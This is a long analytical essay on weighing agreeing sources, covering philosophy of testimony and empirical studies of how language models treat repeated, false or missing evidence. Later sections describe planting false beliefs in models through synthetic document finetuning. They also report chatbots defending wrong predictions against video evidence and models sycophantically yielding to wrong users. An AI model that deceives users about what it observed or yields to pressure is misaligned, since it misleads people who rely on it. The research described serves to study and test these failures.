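Gunn and colleagues describe two more cases, in which the curve has a different shape. They imagine a laboratory test for whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, which fails on pots from certain workshops. If 80% of the pots from those workshops are British, the probability of British origin approaches 0.8 rather than 0.5 as positive results accumulate. If the test still works slightly on those pots, confidence falls, then rises back towards certainty once there are enough results for even a weak test to be conclusive.

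In the simple model, a lone dissenter can make a claim more credible. The model assumes that a shared error reaches all of the sources or none, so if nine sources say the claim is true and one denies it, the denial rules out a shared error and the odds jump to 9⁸, or about 43 million to 1. Nobody should believe that number either, because real mistakes spread to most of the web and miss a page or two. But a little disagreement sometimes does justify more confidence. A few scattered slips in the ten documents, such as one that gives 1990 and another 1992, would be some sign that the writers hadn't all pasted the same line.

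A launch year also has many possible wrong values, so independent mistakes would rarely match. If the writers worked separately, agreement on a year is therefore much better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question. If they didn't, the number of possible years makes no difference, and the ceiling remains 1/c.

### When another expert adds nothing

Goldman raised the same issue about experts. When two experts disagree, a novice doesn't always have good reason to side with the one most other experts support. His counterexamples are a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that the novice hears from four people who all accepted it uncritically.

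He turns this into a calculation. Write X for "the first expert believes the claim" and Y for "the second expert believes it". The likelihood ratio for both together is

[P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

The left-hand factor is what the first expert's opinion is worth alone, and the right-hand factor is what the second adds. A blind follower agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the right-hand factor is 1/1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who sometimes disagrees can also add nothing. If she adopts the guru's view 80% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the factor is still 1. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

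A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when he is wrong. She could have her own evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or she could test his reasons. Suppose the first expert is right 90% of the time, and the second always agrees when he is right but catches half of his mistakes. Her agreement doubles the likelihood ratio from 9 to 18 and raises the credence in his claim from 0.90 to about 0.95. A small group of careful people can therefore provide stronger evidence than a large group of followers.

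David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), agreed that counting heads is often a bad idea but argued that the principle behind Goldman's case is not true in general and that the formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. Lackey went further in 2013, in a reply that Zach Barnett sets out in *Belief Dependence* (2019). Barnett gives the example of a logic exam in which Anna has one answer, Beth and Chad have the opposite one, and Chad copied Beth. A cheat who can see all three papers seems to have no reason to prefer the answer that two students gave.

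Lackey responds by asking how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working, or at least satisfied himself that she is good at logic, his agreement counts for something even though his answer came from her. If he copied without thinking, he would have copied nonsense too. He is then not Beth's equal as a reasoner, which is enough to explain why his agreement is worthless. On this view, we don't need a separate rule about dependence for people who really are equals.

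Barnett replies with a case in which everyone is equally reliable and nobody copies anyone else. Dawn can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, and millions of other people can tell it from the strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. An onlooker should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions' agreement counts as only one application of one method, even if they discovered it separately and never met.

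So Barnett defines dependence by prediction. Chad's opinion depends completely on Beth's if someone who knew how both form their views, and had heard Beth's opinion, could have predicted Chad's with certainty. This definition also handles Lackey's cases. If Chad might have found a mistake in Beth's working, his agreement wasn't certain in advance, so it counts as further evidence. If he only vetted her general ability, his good opinion of her is evidence for her answer, but once that opinion is known, his copied answer adds nothing. Barnett recognises that even an unpredictable answer can add no evidence. If Chad rolls a die and writes the opposite of Beth's answer whenever it lands on six, nobody can predict what he will write, but someone who has seen her answer learns nothing more from his.

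Barnett seems right about this, and the disagreement between Goldman and Lackey shrinks when the cases are described in detail. Most of the dependent opinions Lackey wants to count had some chance of differing if the original was wrong, as Goldman's formula requires. The chicken example matters more for AI, because two models trained on much the same text can share a method without either copying the other. Researchers have measured how often AI reviewers of this kind make the same mistakes.

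The BBC article about the watch seemed to confirm Wikipedia's date of 1991. But if the writer took the year from Wikipedia and would have copied any other plausible year just as readily, the right-hand factor is 1. The BBC's good reputation doesn't help in that case, because the writer didn't apply the BBC's usual care to this date.

### What silence shows

The assistant might reason that if 1991 were wrong, somebody would have said so. Sanford Goldberg named a 2011 paper after this thought, *If that were true I would have heard about it by now*. In a 2022 newspaper article, *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, he describes how it goes wrong. He had told a friend that extreme poverty had fallen a great deal in two decades. The friend, who was well informed, denied it because he would have heard about it, but the news he followed had barely covered it.

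This reasoning is often good. Someone who hasn't heard that the Eiffel Tower has collapsed can be sure it is still standing. Goldberg lists the assumptions behind this reasoning: the facts are easy to observe, competent reporters would find and publish them, and the reports would reach the person relying on the silence.

If s is the probability that the assistant would have met a correction had the claim been false, and nobody would "correct" a true claim, then finding no correction multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1 / (1 − s). For the Eiffel Tower, s is close to 1, so the absence of a correction is overwhelming evidence. For the watch, suppose there is a 50% chance that anyone would notice a wrong launch year, a 40% chance that this person would publish a correction, and a 50% chance that the assistant's search would find it. Then s is 0.1, and finding no correction raises a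 credence of 0.5 to only 0.53.

In the real case, people did find the right year but had trouble getting the correction accepted. A rule of preferring well-known publications usually keeps errors out, but once one of those publications contains an error, the same rule makes it harder to correct. The reader then sees no dissent and can't tell whether nobody found a mistake or somebody found one and couldn't get the correction accepted.

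An assistant can also easily count the same evidence twice, once as agreement and once as a lack of contradiction. If ten retrieved pages all give 1991 as a launch date, the fact that none of them gives 1989 adds no evidence. A lack of contradiction is extra evidence only if it comes from sources the assistant hasn't already counted, such as a collectors' forum where people argue about launch dates and would have disputed a wrong one.

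Missing support can matter as well as missing dissent. *The paradoxical nature of easily improvable evidence* (2022) describes a model in which one more piece of weak evidence for a hypothesis makes it less probable, because a question that has attracted that much interest should have produced stronger evidence by now. It may therefore be reasonable, in some situations, to lose confidence in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it, though psychologists who had seen people do this treated it as a mistake. If forty articles discuss the watch's launch and none cites a catalogue, a press release or an advertisement from 1991, the assistant might wonder why. If there are only ten passing mentions of a cheap watch, it would be unreasonable to expect any of them to cite a catalogue.

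### Why stories that fit together can be false

Sources often make different claims that support one another, rather than all making the same claim as in the cases so far. For example, one writer says the watch came out in 1991, another says that shops first stocked it that Christmas, and a third remembers it as new when he started school in 1992. The American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same detailed story, their agreement can make the story highly probable, because they would be very unlikely to agree by chance. Later philosophers hoped to build a general theory of justification on this idea, in which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

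The Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson argued in *Against Coherence* (2005) that Lewis's example depends on the witnesses being independent and each being at least slightly credible alone. Agreement can amplify credibility that is already there but can't create it. If a witness is as likely to tell the story when it is false as when it is true, her likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios together still gives 1.

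Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had proved a stronger result in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), and Olsson has a similar one. No measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two stories is more likely to be true, even if everything else is equal. An invented example shows why. Two stories each contain three details, and three independent witnesses each report one detail. Before any witness reports, the probabilities are as follows.

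| | All details true | One false | Two false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story A | 10% | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Story B | 10% | 0% | 50% | 40% |

Let x be how likely a witness is to report a detail if it is false, divided by how likely she is to report it if it is true. Once all three details have come in, the probability that the whole story is true is

p₀ / (p₀ + p₁x + p₂x² + p₃x³)

where p₀ to p₃ are the four probabilities in the story's row. With good witnesses, for whom x is 0.1, story A comes out at 0.90 and story B at 0.95. With poor ones, for whom x is 0.5, A comes out at 0.40 and B at 0.36. The order has reversed, although the stories are the same. A measure of coherence looks only at the stories, so whichever one it ranks higher will be the less probable of the two for some witnesses. Bovens and Hartmann concluded that some pairs of stories simply can't be ranked by coherence.

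Coherence is still evidence. Both stories started at 10%, and agreement among even the poor witnesses raised them a good deal. But to judge how much weight to give that agreement, a reader has to know something about the witnesses, especially whether they worked separately. If one person wrote all three accounts, their consistency mainly shows that the writer was careful.

A reader can also make a set of claims fit together better while making them less likely to all be true. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994 that people often remove a conflict by adding a belief. In the watch example, the 1990 exam story conflicts with a 1991 launch. If the assistant adds that the writer had been given a prototype, the conflict disappears. But the larger set of claims can't be more probable than the original set, because every added claim must also be true.

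A claim's fit with what someone already believes is even weaker evidence when the same people supplied both the claim and the beliefs. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, makes this point against the view that someone may defer to an authority if she judges, after honest reflection, that the resulting beliefs will survive further honest reflection. Someone who grew up in a cult can easily pass that test because the cult also taught her most of what she reflects with, and a community's beliefs survive such reflection better the more closed it is.

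## How models respond when every document they read agrees

A careful reader of ten documents that agree would check whether the writers had copied one another, and would count any copies as one report. Most of the language models that researchers have tested don't do this, and some accept false claims about as readily as true ones. The experiments in this section cover text that a model reads when it answers; falsehoods in its training text are a separate problem.

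### How the prompt competes with training

Training may have made 1989 a likely continuation of "Casio launched the F-91W in", and the prompt may also state a year. Both affect the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. Before producing each token, the model uses a mechanism called attention, which assigns a weight to every earlier token in the prompt and draws mostly on the heavily weighted ones. If the current sentence resembles an earlier passage, attention tends to pick out whatever followed that passage and raise its score.

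In a simplified example, suppose training alone makes 1989 four times as likely as 1991, and each document that says 1991 triples the odds of 1991. After one document, 1989 is still ahead by 4 to 3. After two, 1991 leads by 9 to 4, and after ten it leads by about 15,000 to 1. Independent reports that agree would multiply the odds in the same way, but here the result is the same even if the documents are copies of one another. Real models don't combine evidence so evenly, partly because the shares of attention have a fixed total, which ten copies must divide. But training gives a model little reason to discount copies, because it rewards correct prediction of the next token, and a sentence that has appeared twice is fairly likely to appear again, whether or not it is true.

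Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated the effect of repeated text from the effect of additional sources. They gave 13 models tables about fictional people, buildings and events, in which two sources disagreed about one detail, such as a date of birth. With one table on each side, most models favoured a government agency over a social media user. When two different users supplied identical tables, every model switched to the users' version, and the average preference moved by 34 percentage points. It moved by 30 points when the same user supplied both tables. When the table appeared only once, under a heading that named both users, the average preference moved by only 6 points, and the models kept to the government's version.

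Seeing the text twice influenced the models much more than having two sources for it. They had to choose an option without writing out any reasoning, so models that reason first may do better. Telling them that simple repetition should not influence their choice weakened the effect but usually didn't restore their original preferences. Retraining worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same probabilities with and without the repeated table. This training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

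### One misleading passage is often enough

A single false passage may be enough to mislead a model. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, tested three fairly small models on questions that come with supporting passages. For 3,000 of the questions, another model rewrote the passages to be plausible but wrong. The models answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with a correct one and 15 times with a false one. Without a passage, the share of right answers varied widely between questions. With the correct passage, it was mostly close to 100%, and with the false one, it was mostly close to zero.

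The team also calculated an uncertainty score for each token the models wrote:

U = K / Σ (a_k + 1)

where a_1 to a_K are the model's raw scores for the K likeliest tokens. Higher scores mean lower uncertainty. Some questions were ones that a model usually got right on its own and usually got wrong after reading the false passage. On these, uncertainty in the most confident parts of the answer stayed low. This is a worse failure than accepting a claim that nothing contradicts, because the model had learned the right answer in training and still showed no sign of doubt. Probes on the models' activations detected unreliable answers better than the uncertainty scores did.

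In *The SMeL Test* (2025), Ahdritz and Kleiman gave models sources that a person would dismiss at once, such as a fan fiction story in which a character recalls that a federal agency has a budget of $9.5 billion. They invented 600 agencies, crimes and disasters so that no model could already know about them. Each prompt contained one untrustworthy document and 15 irrelevant web pages, and told the model to ignore unreliable sources and to decline if it wasn't confident. Every model still repeated the untrustworthy document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, and larger models in the same family were no better than smaller ones.

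The models did much better when a reliable document gave a slightly different figure. This is partly because the task is easier when a model can answer from the better source instead of declining. But all of the models could identify the more trustworthy sources when asked directly, so they had the information they needed to doubt the story and didn't use it until another document offered a different answer. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and those that reasoned before answering did clearly better, so failure rates are probably lower now.

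A model can also classify a claim as false and still restate it faithfully. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, gave nine models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some lists were true, some had real names and dates swapped, and some used invented ones. The models first classified each list as one of these three kinds. The best model got 54% right, where guessing would get about 33%. The models then wrote the facts out as sentences, and another model graded the faithfulness of the results from 1 to 5. The lists with swapped facts scored only 0.05 lower than the true ones. For the largest models, the average was 4.94 for lists they had classified as true and 4.92 for lists they had classified as false.

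The result shows that a user can't infer from a fluent, faithful summary that the model found the contents plausible. It isn't evidence of gullibility, because following the data was right in that task. There were a few exceptions. Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year for the Battle of White Mountain, 1620, when the data gave 2013. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he hadn't been born yet. In both cases it relied on facts from training that conflicted with the data.

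### Copies count as confirmations

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran the most direct test of the ten-document problem in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*. They gave four models claims about invented people, along with news reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Nothing the models had learned could contradict the claims. They varied the number of reports and their wording, and sometimes added a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and should count as one source. The table shows the percentage of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

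| Model | 1 report | 3 copies | 10 copies | 3 reports in different words | 3 copies with note | 10 copies with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6 | 71 | 44 | 34 | 74 | 51 |
| phi4 14B | 21 | 90 | 50 | 97 | 82 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 79 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 85 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

With no report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. With reports, they accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones. This was unavoidable because nothing in the inputs distinguished the two, but it means the models' doubt gave no information about which claims were false. The models could still have judged correctly how much weight to give copies of a report. Two reprints add no evidence to the first report, yet they raised acceptance from 6% to 71% for Llama and from 21% to 90% for phi4, and neither rate changed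 significantly when the note said that the copies had one source.

Llama responded mainly to the names of the outlets. When all three copies came from a single outlet, it accepted none of the claims. Phi4 still accepted 62%, so it was responding to repetition as well as to the names. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

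Three copies of a report did not persuade Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly more often than one report did, but three differently worded reports persuaded it every time. That is reasonable if different wording suggests separate reporting, although anyone can reword a story. A note saying that the three reports were rewrites of one story lowered acceptance from 100% to 36%. When a note said that the copies were reprints, the model should have treated them like a single report, which it accepted 64% of the time. Instead, it accepted none of them, and none of the true claims either. Metales and colleagues conclude that it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting sources.

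Some of this credulity comes from having to answer "true" or "false". When Gemini 2.5 Pro could also answer "unsure", it accepted only 11% of the false claims after one report and was unsure about the rest. Acceptance rose to 59% with three copies and 100% with three different wordings. With the note about reprints, the model was unsure about every claim, which is a sensible response to undercutting evidence.

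Llama and phi4 accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. This drop was probably not a response to the risk of shared error, although that risk should produce one. Both models ignored an explicit statement that the copies shared a source, so they are unlikely to have inferred this from the number of copies. Llama also accepted fewer claims when the extra reports were about unrelated claims. Better evidence of suspicion comes from a version in which identical reports carried the names of Reuters, the Associated Press and BBC News. Acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because three rival news organisations would rarely print the same words.

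Copying is common enough for this to matter in practice. In a sample of 200,000 English news articles, the team's software matched 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, and it must have missed many whose partners weren't in the sample. In a simulated stream of news, showing each model only one report from every group of copies reduced the share of copied false claims it accepted from 57% to 33% for phi4 and from 63% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of true claims accepted fell by at most about four percentage points. But the software compared wording, and it matched none of 600 articles that language models had rewritten. A second method, which looked for reports that added few new names or figures, caught about 90% of the rewrites by phi4 but only 17% of real articles that journalists had based on a shared source.

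The problem gets worse when models read one another's conclusions. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes a group of agents (models that act through tools and messages) that all got their information from one feed. The group accepted a rumour more than half of the time, both when the agents voted and when another model reviewed their conclusions with access to the original material. The agents can give different explanations for their views while all relying on the same unverified connection.

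### Noticing missing evidence

Researchers have had more success in teaching models to recognise that they don't have enough evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, call the evidence available at a given moment an evidence state. A model has evidence-state calibration if its confidence before answering matches its chance of answering correctly, and changes by the same amount when the evidence changes:

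c(x₂) − c(x₁) ≈ p(x₂) − p(x₁)

where x₁ and x₂ are two evidence states for the same question, c is the model's confidence and p is its chance of being right.

In their training method, SuffiCE, the researchers first show a model many different subsets of the evidence for each question. The model answers ten times from each subset, and they record the fraction of right answers. They then ask the model whether to answer or seek more information, and train the probability it gives to answering towards that fraction. In tests of four models on two sets of medical cases and one set of trivia questions, the method reduced the average squared error of the models' confidence by 20 to 60% and raised the AUROC by up to 0.16.

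Before this training, confidence rose with each relevant paragraph, even when the crucial one was missing. Some of the trivia questions require three facts in a row. With only the first two, an untrained model had a confidence of 0.71 but was right 6% of the time. Training lowered its confidence to 0.16. In a medical case, a newborn had a bowel obstruction that only a biopsy could explain. Given the history and an X-ray, the model named the right disease in four of ten attempts. Its confidence was 0.99 before training and 0.51 after. With the biopsy result added, it was right every time, and the trained model's confidence rose to 0.97.

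None of the evidence in these tests was false, though some states lacked an important fact and some trivia states included irrelevant paragraphs. SuffiCE therefore addresses missing evidence. There is no reason to expect it to detect the error when ten documents agree on the wrong year, because those documents look complete to the model.

Adding false documents to the training data would help only if their text differed from that of true ones, for instance if false dates tended to appear on pages without sources. Someone would also have to know the right dates.

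### When the evidence does conflict

Models also respond poorly to contradictions, which makes it harder to blame these failures on the lack of contradiction. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran real or simulated laboratory tasks, such as working out which chemicals were in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each step in a sample of the agents' records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result but did not use it. In 71% it never changed a belief, and in 26% it revised a belief because a test had refuted it.

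Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes the last figure, 26%, as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output. This is slightly misleading because the 26% is a share of all the records, which may include some in which no result contradicted the agent's hypothesis, so agents didn't necessarily ignore three out of four refutations. The other figures still suggest that agents often fail to use evidence they have collected themselves. They ignored evidence less often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%) than in those that mostly involved following a procedure (82%), where there is less to revise.

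*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) ran agents on data analysis questions in three versions, with the evidence for the expected answer intact, removed or reversed. Harmless changes, such as shuffling the data, left 98% of answers the same. When the evidence was removed, agents based on Claude noticed but often gave the expected answer anyway, and still earned 77% of the benchmark's credit. Their answers often stayed the same even when the evidence was reversed.

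This seems to conflict with the finding that a single false passage can overturn what a model has learned. A likely explanation is that a model can simply repeat the answer a passage states, but it has to analyze a table of measurements to find that they contradict the expected answer. Skipping this step may also be a habit that developers can change. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), a research agent planned tests and collected evidence but never spontaneously stated a belief and updated it. When a protocol required it to assign each hypothesis a probability and revise that probability after each result, it revised its beliefs in both directions.

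Models abandon their answers much more readily when a user tells them that they are wrong. The question is whether they do so selectively. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, chose questions that a model answered the same way every time, then had a simulated user insist on a different answer. The user was right if the model was wrong, and wrong if the model was right. If H is how often the model gave in to a user who was right, and F how often it gave in to one who was wrong, its ability to tell the two apart is

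d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that gives in equally often to both kinds of user scores 0. One that gives in 74% of the time when the user is right and 16% when the user is wrong scores about 1.6.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro scored between 1.5 and 1.8. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Ministral models scored below 0.9, and Llama 3.3 70B gave in at least 96% of the time whether or not the user was right. Citing a textbook without saying what was in it made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made four of them worse at distinguishing users who were right from those who were wrong, even though the books were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

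Basta and colleagues then instructed three of the models to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived checking. When the user claimed to be an authority, Llama gave in to wrong users 11% of the time, down from 97% without the instruction, but it also accepted only 38% of valid corrections, down from 99%. GPT-6 Luna also gave in less often to both right and wrong users, and became no better at telling them apart. Instructions like this mostly change how often a model doubts its answer, and do little to make it doubt wrong answers more than right ones.

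### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Current models also differ greatly in how readily they admit they don't know something. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, tests this with factual questions and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (at maximum effort). In late October it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (also at maximum effort), 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

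A low rate doesn't by itself show good judgement, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In earlier results from autumn 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. The test also measures what models do when they can't recall an answer, whereas an assistant that has just read ten documents giving 1991 has an answer available. Even an assistant that reliably admits ignorance may therefore report the wrong year without expressing doubt.

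### Doubting information that is true

Models that trust their training over what they read will reject some falsehoods, but also some true news. Metales and colleagues tested this with false claims about well-known facts and with legitimate updates to such facts. When given three differently worded reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 31% of the false claims and 41% of the updates. It therefore doubted 69% of the false claims and 59% of the updates, so its doubt raised the odds that a claim was false by a factor of only about 1.2. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and phi4 the factor was about 1.04, which is almost useless. These models were mostly detecting that a claim was unfamiliar, which is as true of legitimate updates as of false claims.

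Some chatbots have stuck to a prediction even when shown evidence against it. Science News describes videos in which a YouTuber asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. They predicted that the loose end would drop. He then let go on live video and easily kept the pen level with one hand. ChatGPT replied, "I saw the pen rotate exactly as expected," and continued to defend its prediction. All three chatbots could identify the pen's colour and brand, so they had some access to the image. These are anecdotes, but they show why a developer can't make a model more discerning just by making it trust its inputs less. The model would become more likely to doubt both the ten documents about the watch and a press release with the correct date.

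## Models trained on text that is uniformly wrong

Falsehoods in the training text change the model's weights, so they affect every conversation, while documents in a prompt affect only one. Suppose every page about the F-91W in a developer's training text gives the date as 1991. After training, the model can't go back to those pages to look for signs of copying. Any doubt about the date has to come from how training treats a claim that every source repeats.

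### Why prediction rewards the consensus

During training, a model pays a penalty of −log₂ p bits for each token, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If a fraction q of the passages give 1991 and the rest give 1989, a model that gives 1991 a probability of p pays on average

loss = −q log₂ p − (1 − q) log₂(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when the probability the model gives a date equals the share of training passages that give it. If 80% of the passages give 1991, the best probability for 1991 is 0.8, and if they all do, it is 1. In the second case, a model that reserved 10% for other years would add about 0.15 bits to its loss every time the date came up, with no reduction elsewhere to offset it. When the passages all agree, training therefore pushes the model towards certainty, whether or not the date is right.

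A model could in principle predict "1991" while its activations marked the date as doubtful, much as a historian can predict what a medieval book will say about the planets. But training rewards marking the date as doubtful only if this helps the model predict some other text.

The other text could matter because prediction is closely related to compression. With a suitable code, a passage that a model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The principle of minimum description length, which comes from statistics, favours the model with the lowest total

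L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D | M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help. True claims often help to predict one another. A 1989 launch would help to predict price lists and repair manuals from 1990 that mention the watch. On a 1991 launch they are all surprises, and storing them takes extra bits. Perhaps, then, training favours the truth because it is cheaper to store.

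This idea has two problems. First, a compressor has to reproduce its text, including the mistakes, so if every page gives 1991, the model must store 1991 however badly that date fits the rest of the text. Second, a falsehood can take as little space to encode as the truth if the rest of the text contains errors that agree with it. For example, the price lists would fit a 1991 launch perfectly if somebody had redated them to match.

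### Random errors and coherent errors

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the idea on small models trained from scratch on maths. The main collection had 5,000 problems, and each appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the wrong solutions contained random errors. In the other they all followed a single false rule for each type of problem. The models then had to divide their probability between the right solution and every wrong one that the error-generating program could have written:

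share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(wrong solution i))

A model that merely matched the frequencies in its text would score 50% in both versions.

The usual test compares the right answer with just one wrong answer, which makes models look better than they are. If a model assigns half of its probability to the right answer and can't predict which of twelve errors will appear, it spreads the other half over all twelve, at about 4% each. The right answer then easily beats any single error, although the model gives right and wrong answers the same total probability.

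The models gave correct solutions more probability than random errors, but about the same probability as errors that followed a coherent rule. At 86 million parameters, the largest size in this experiment, correct solutions held 59.0% of the probability against random errors and 48.8% against the coherent rule, or 49.3% when the two solutions were equally long. The usual test would have given 87.4% for random errors. For models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, the figures were 54.5 to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3 to 50.7% against coherent ones. When every "France" in Wikipedia paragraphs was changed to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo", the models preferred the true paragraph in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

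The most important factor seems to have been whether a model could predict the error. In one variation, a single digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared, a pattern the models could learn. The share of the correct solutions fell to between 43 and 45%, though the models still gave them more probability than the particular wrong answer that matched the digit. When the wrong answer depended on a calculation that the models never learned, the correct solutions kept their small advantage.

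An earlier version of the paper presented such results as evidence that models favor the truth because it compresses better, a claim Krestnikov has since withdrawn. Training on two false rules instead of one had raised the score on the usual test from 47 to 79%, but the share stayed at 48%. Adding up to 64 constants to a single false rule, so that it takes more space to store, didn't raise the share either. Models' preference did shift from one false rule toward the truth, and Krestnikov can't explain why. Compression is still a reasonable guess about why coherent errors survive, but these experiments don't measure it.

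The training text also favoured the truth more than uniformly wrong text would, because every wrong solution had a correct counterpart that contradicted it. When 60% of the text followed the false rule, models preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they preferred it in 90%. There is no reason to expect this trend to reverse when the correct solutions disappear. Scattered typing errors in the watch's launch year would behave like the random errors, and a date that everyone copied from Wikipedia would behave like the false rule. However, the models were tiny and trained only on maths, and a large model has much more knowledge that a false claim might conflict with.

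### Falsehoods implanted on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for instance to see how it behaves when it thinks nobody checks its work. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. The researchers write a detailed account of a world in which the false claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, writes documents of those kinds, and revises each one for consistency. The researchers train the target model on the results, typically 40,000 documents, as if they were ordinary training text.

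Every new document supports the false claim, but the model's original training text may not. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) sorted 24 false claims by how hard they should be to implant.

| Type of claim | Example | What the model already knows against it |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the original training text ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Nothing |
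| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Some chemistry |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic physics |

The first type comes closest to a claim that nothing contradicts. The other three test whether older knowledge can produce doubt when all the recent documents agree.

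Slocum and colleagues measured how deeply a model held a belief in three ways, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B. First, they checked whether the model used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it. A model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F rather than 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Second, they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, asking it to find the mistakes in a text containing the claim, and having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Third, they used probes to check whether the model's activations treated the claim like a true statement.

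Most of the beliefs passed the first two tests. The warning about false training lowered belief only slightly, and models usually failed to find the implanted error in a text. In debates they often defended the claim with supporting details from the synthetic documents. Egregious errors were the main exception. (Claims placed only in the prompt collapsed under the same pressure.)

Slocum and colleagues also implanted six falsehoods in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and tried four methods of making it reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens. None consistently reduced its belief in the falsehoods, even though the prompts told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether that knowledge contradicted other known facts. In one case the model recalled that 350°F was common advice for baking cakes, weighed this against the implanted 450°F and chose 450°F.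 When a model reached a conclusion early in its reasoning, it rarely reversed it. The researchers suspect that training for reasoning doesn't reward models for criticising what they already believe. These are 2025 models, and a stronger reasoner might do better.

Whether a model doubted a claim also depended on how the question was worded. Wang and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used that law to solve a physics problem, but when they showed it descriptions of both laws and asked which was more likely, it chose the inverse square. On this side-by-side question, their strictest test, belief fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. But the question includes the correct alternative, so the model's input does contradict the false claim. A user who only asks the model to solve a physics problem would get the wrong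 answer with no warning.

The probe results are the most relevant to doubt without contradiction. Ordinary probes, trained on general true and false statements, classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then tried to build better probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 claims that they hadn't implanted, and trained probes to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics before testing them on the one left out. These probes caught most of the falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events before the model's original training cutoff and all of those about later events.

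The probes found signs of falsehood in the model's activations mainly where the claim clashed with other things the model had learned, and found none where it didn't. Even these signs may not be a form of disbelief. The synthetic documents used more words that express surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that instead. The model's starting point also matters. Many of the false recent events were already plausible to Llama before the team implanted them, because the team had chosen surprising real events to replace.

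Training on a falsehood can also remove an existing sign of doubt. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) used a tool that translates a model's activations into the words they make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong" in its output. In models that had each learned one falsehood from synthetic documents, these words still appeared when the text contained other false claims, but not when it contained the learned one. The models also became worse at telling real things from invented ones.

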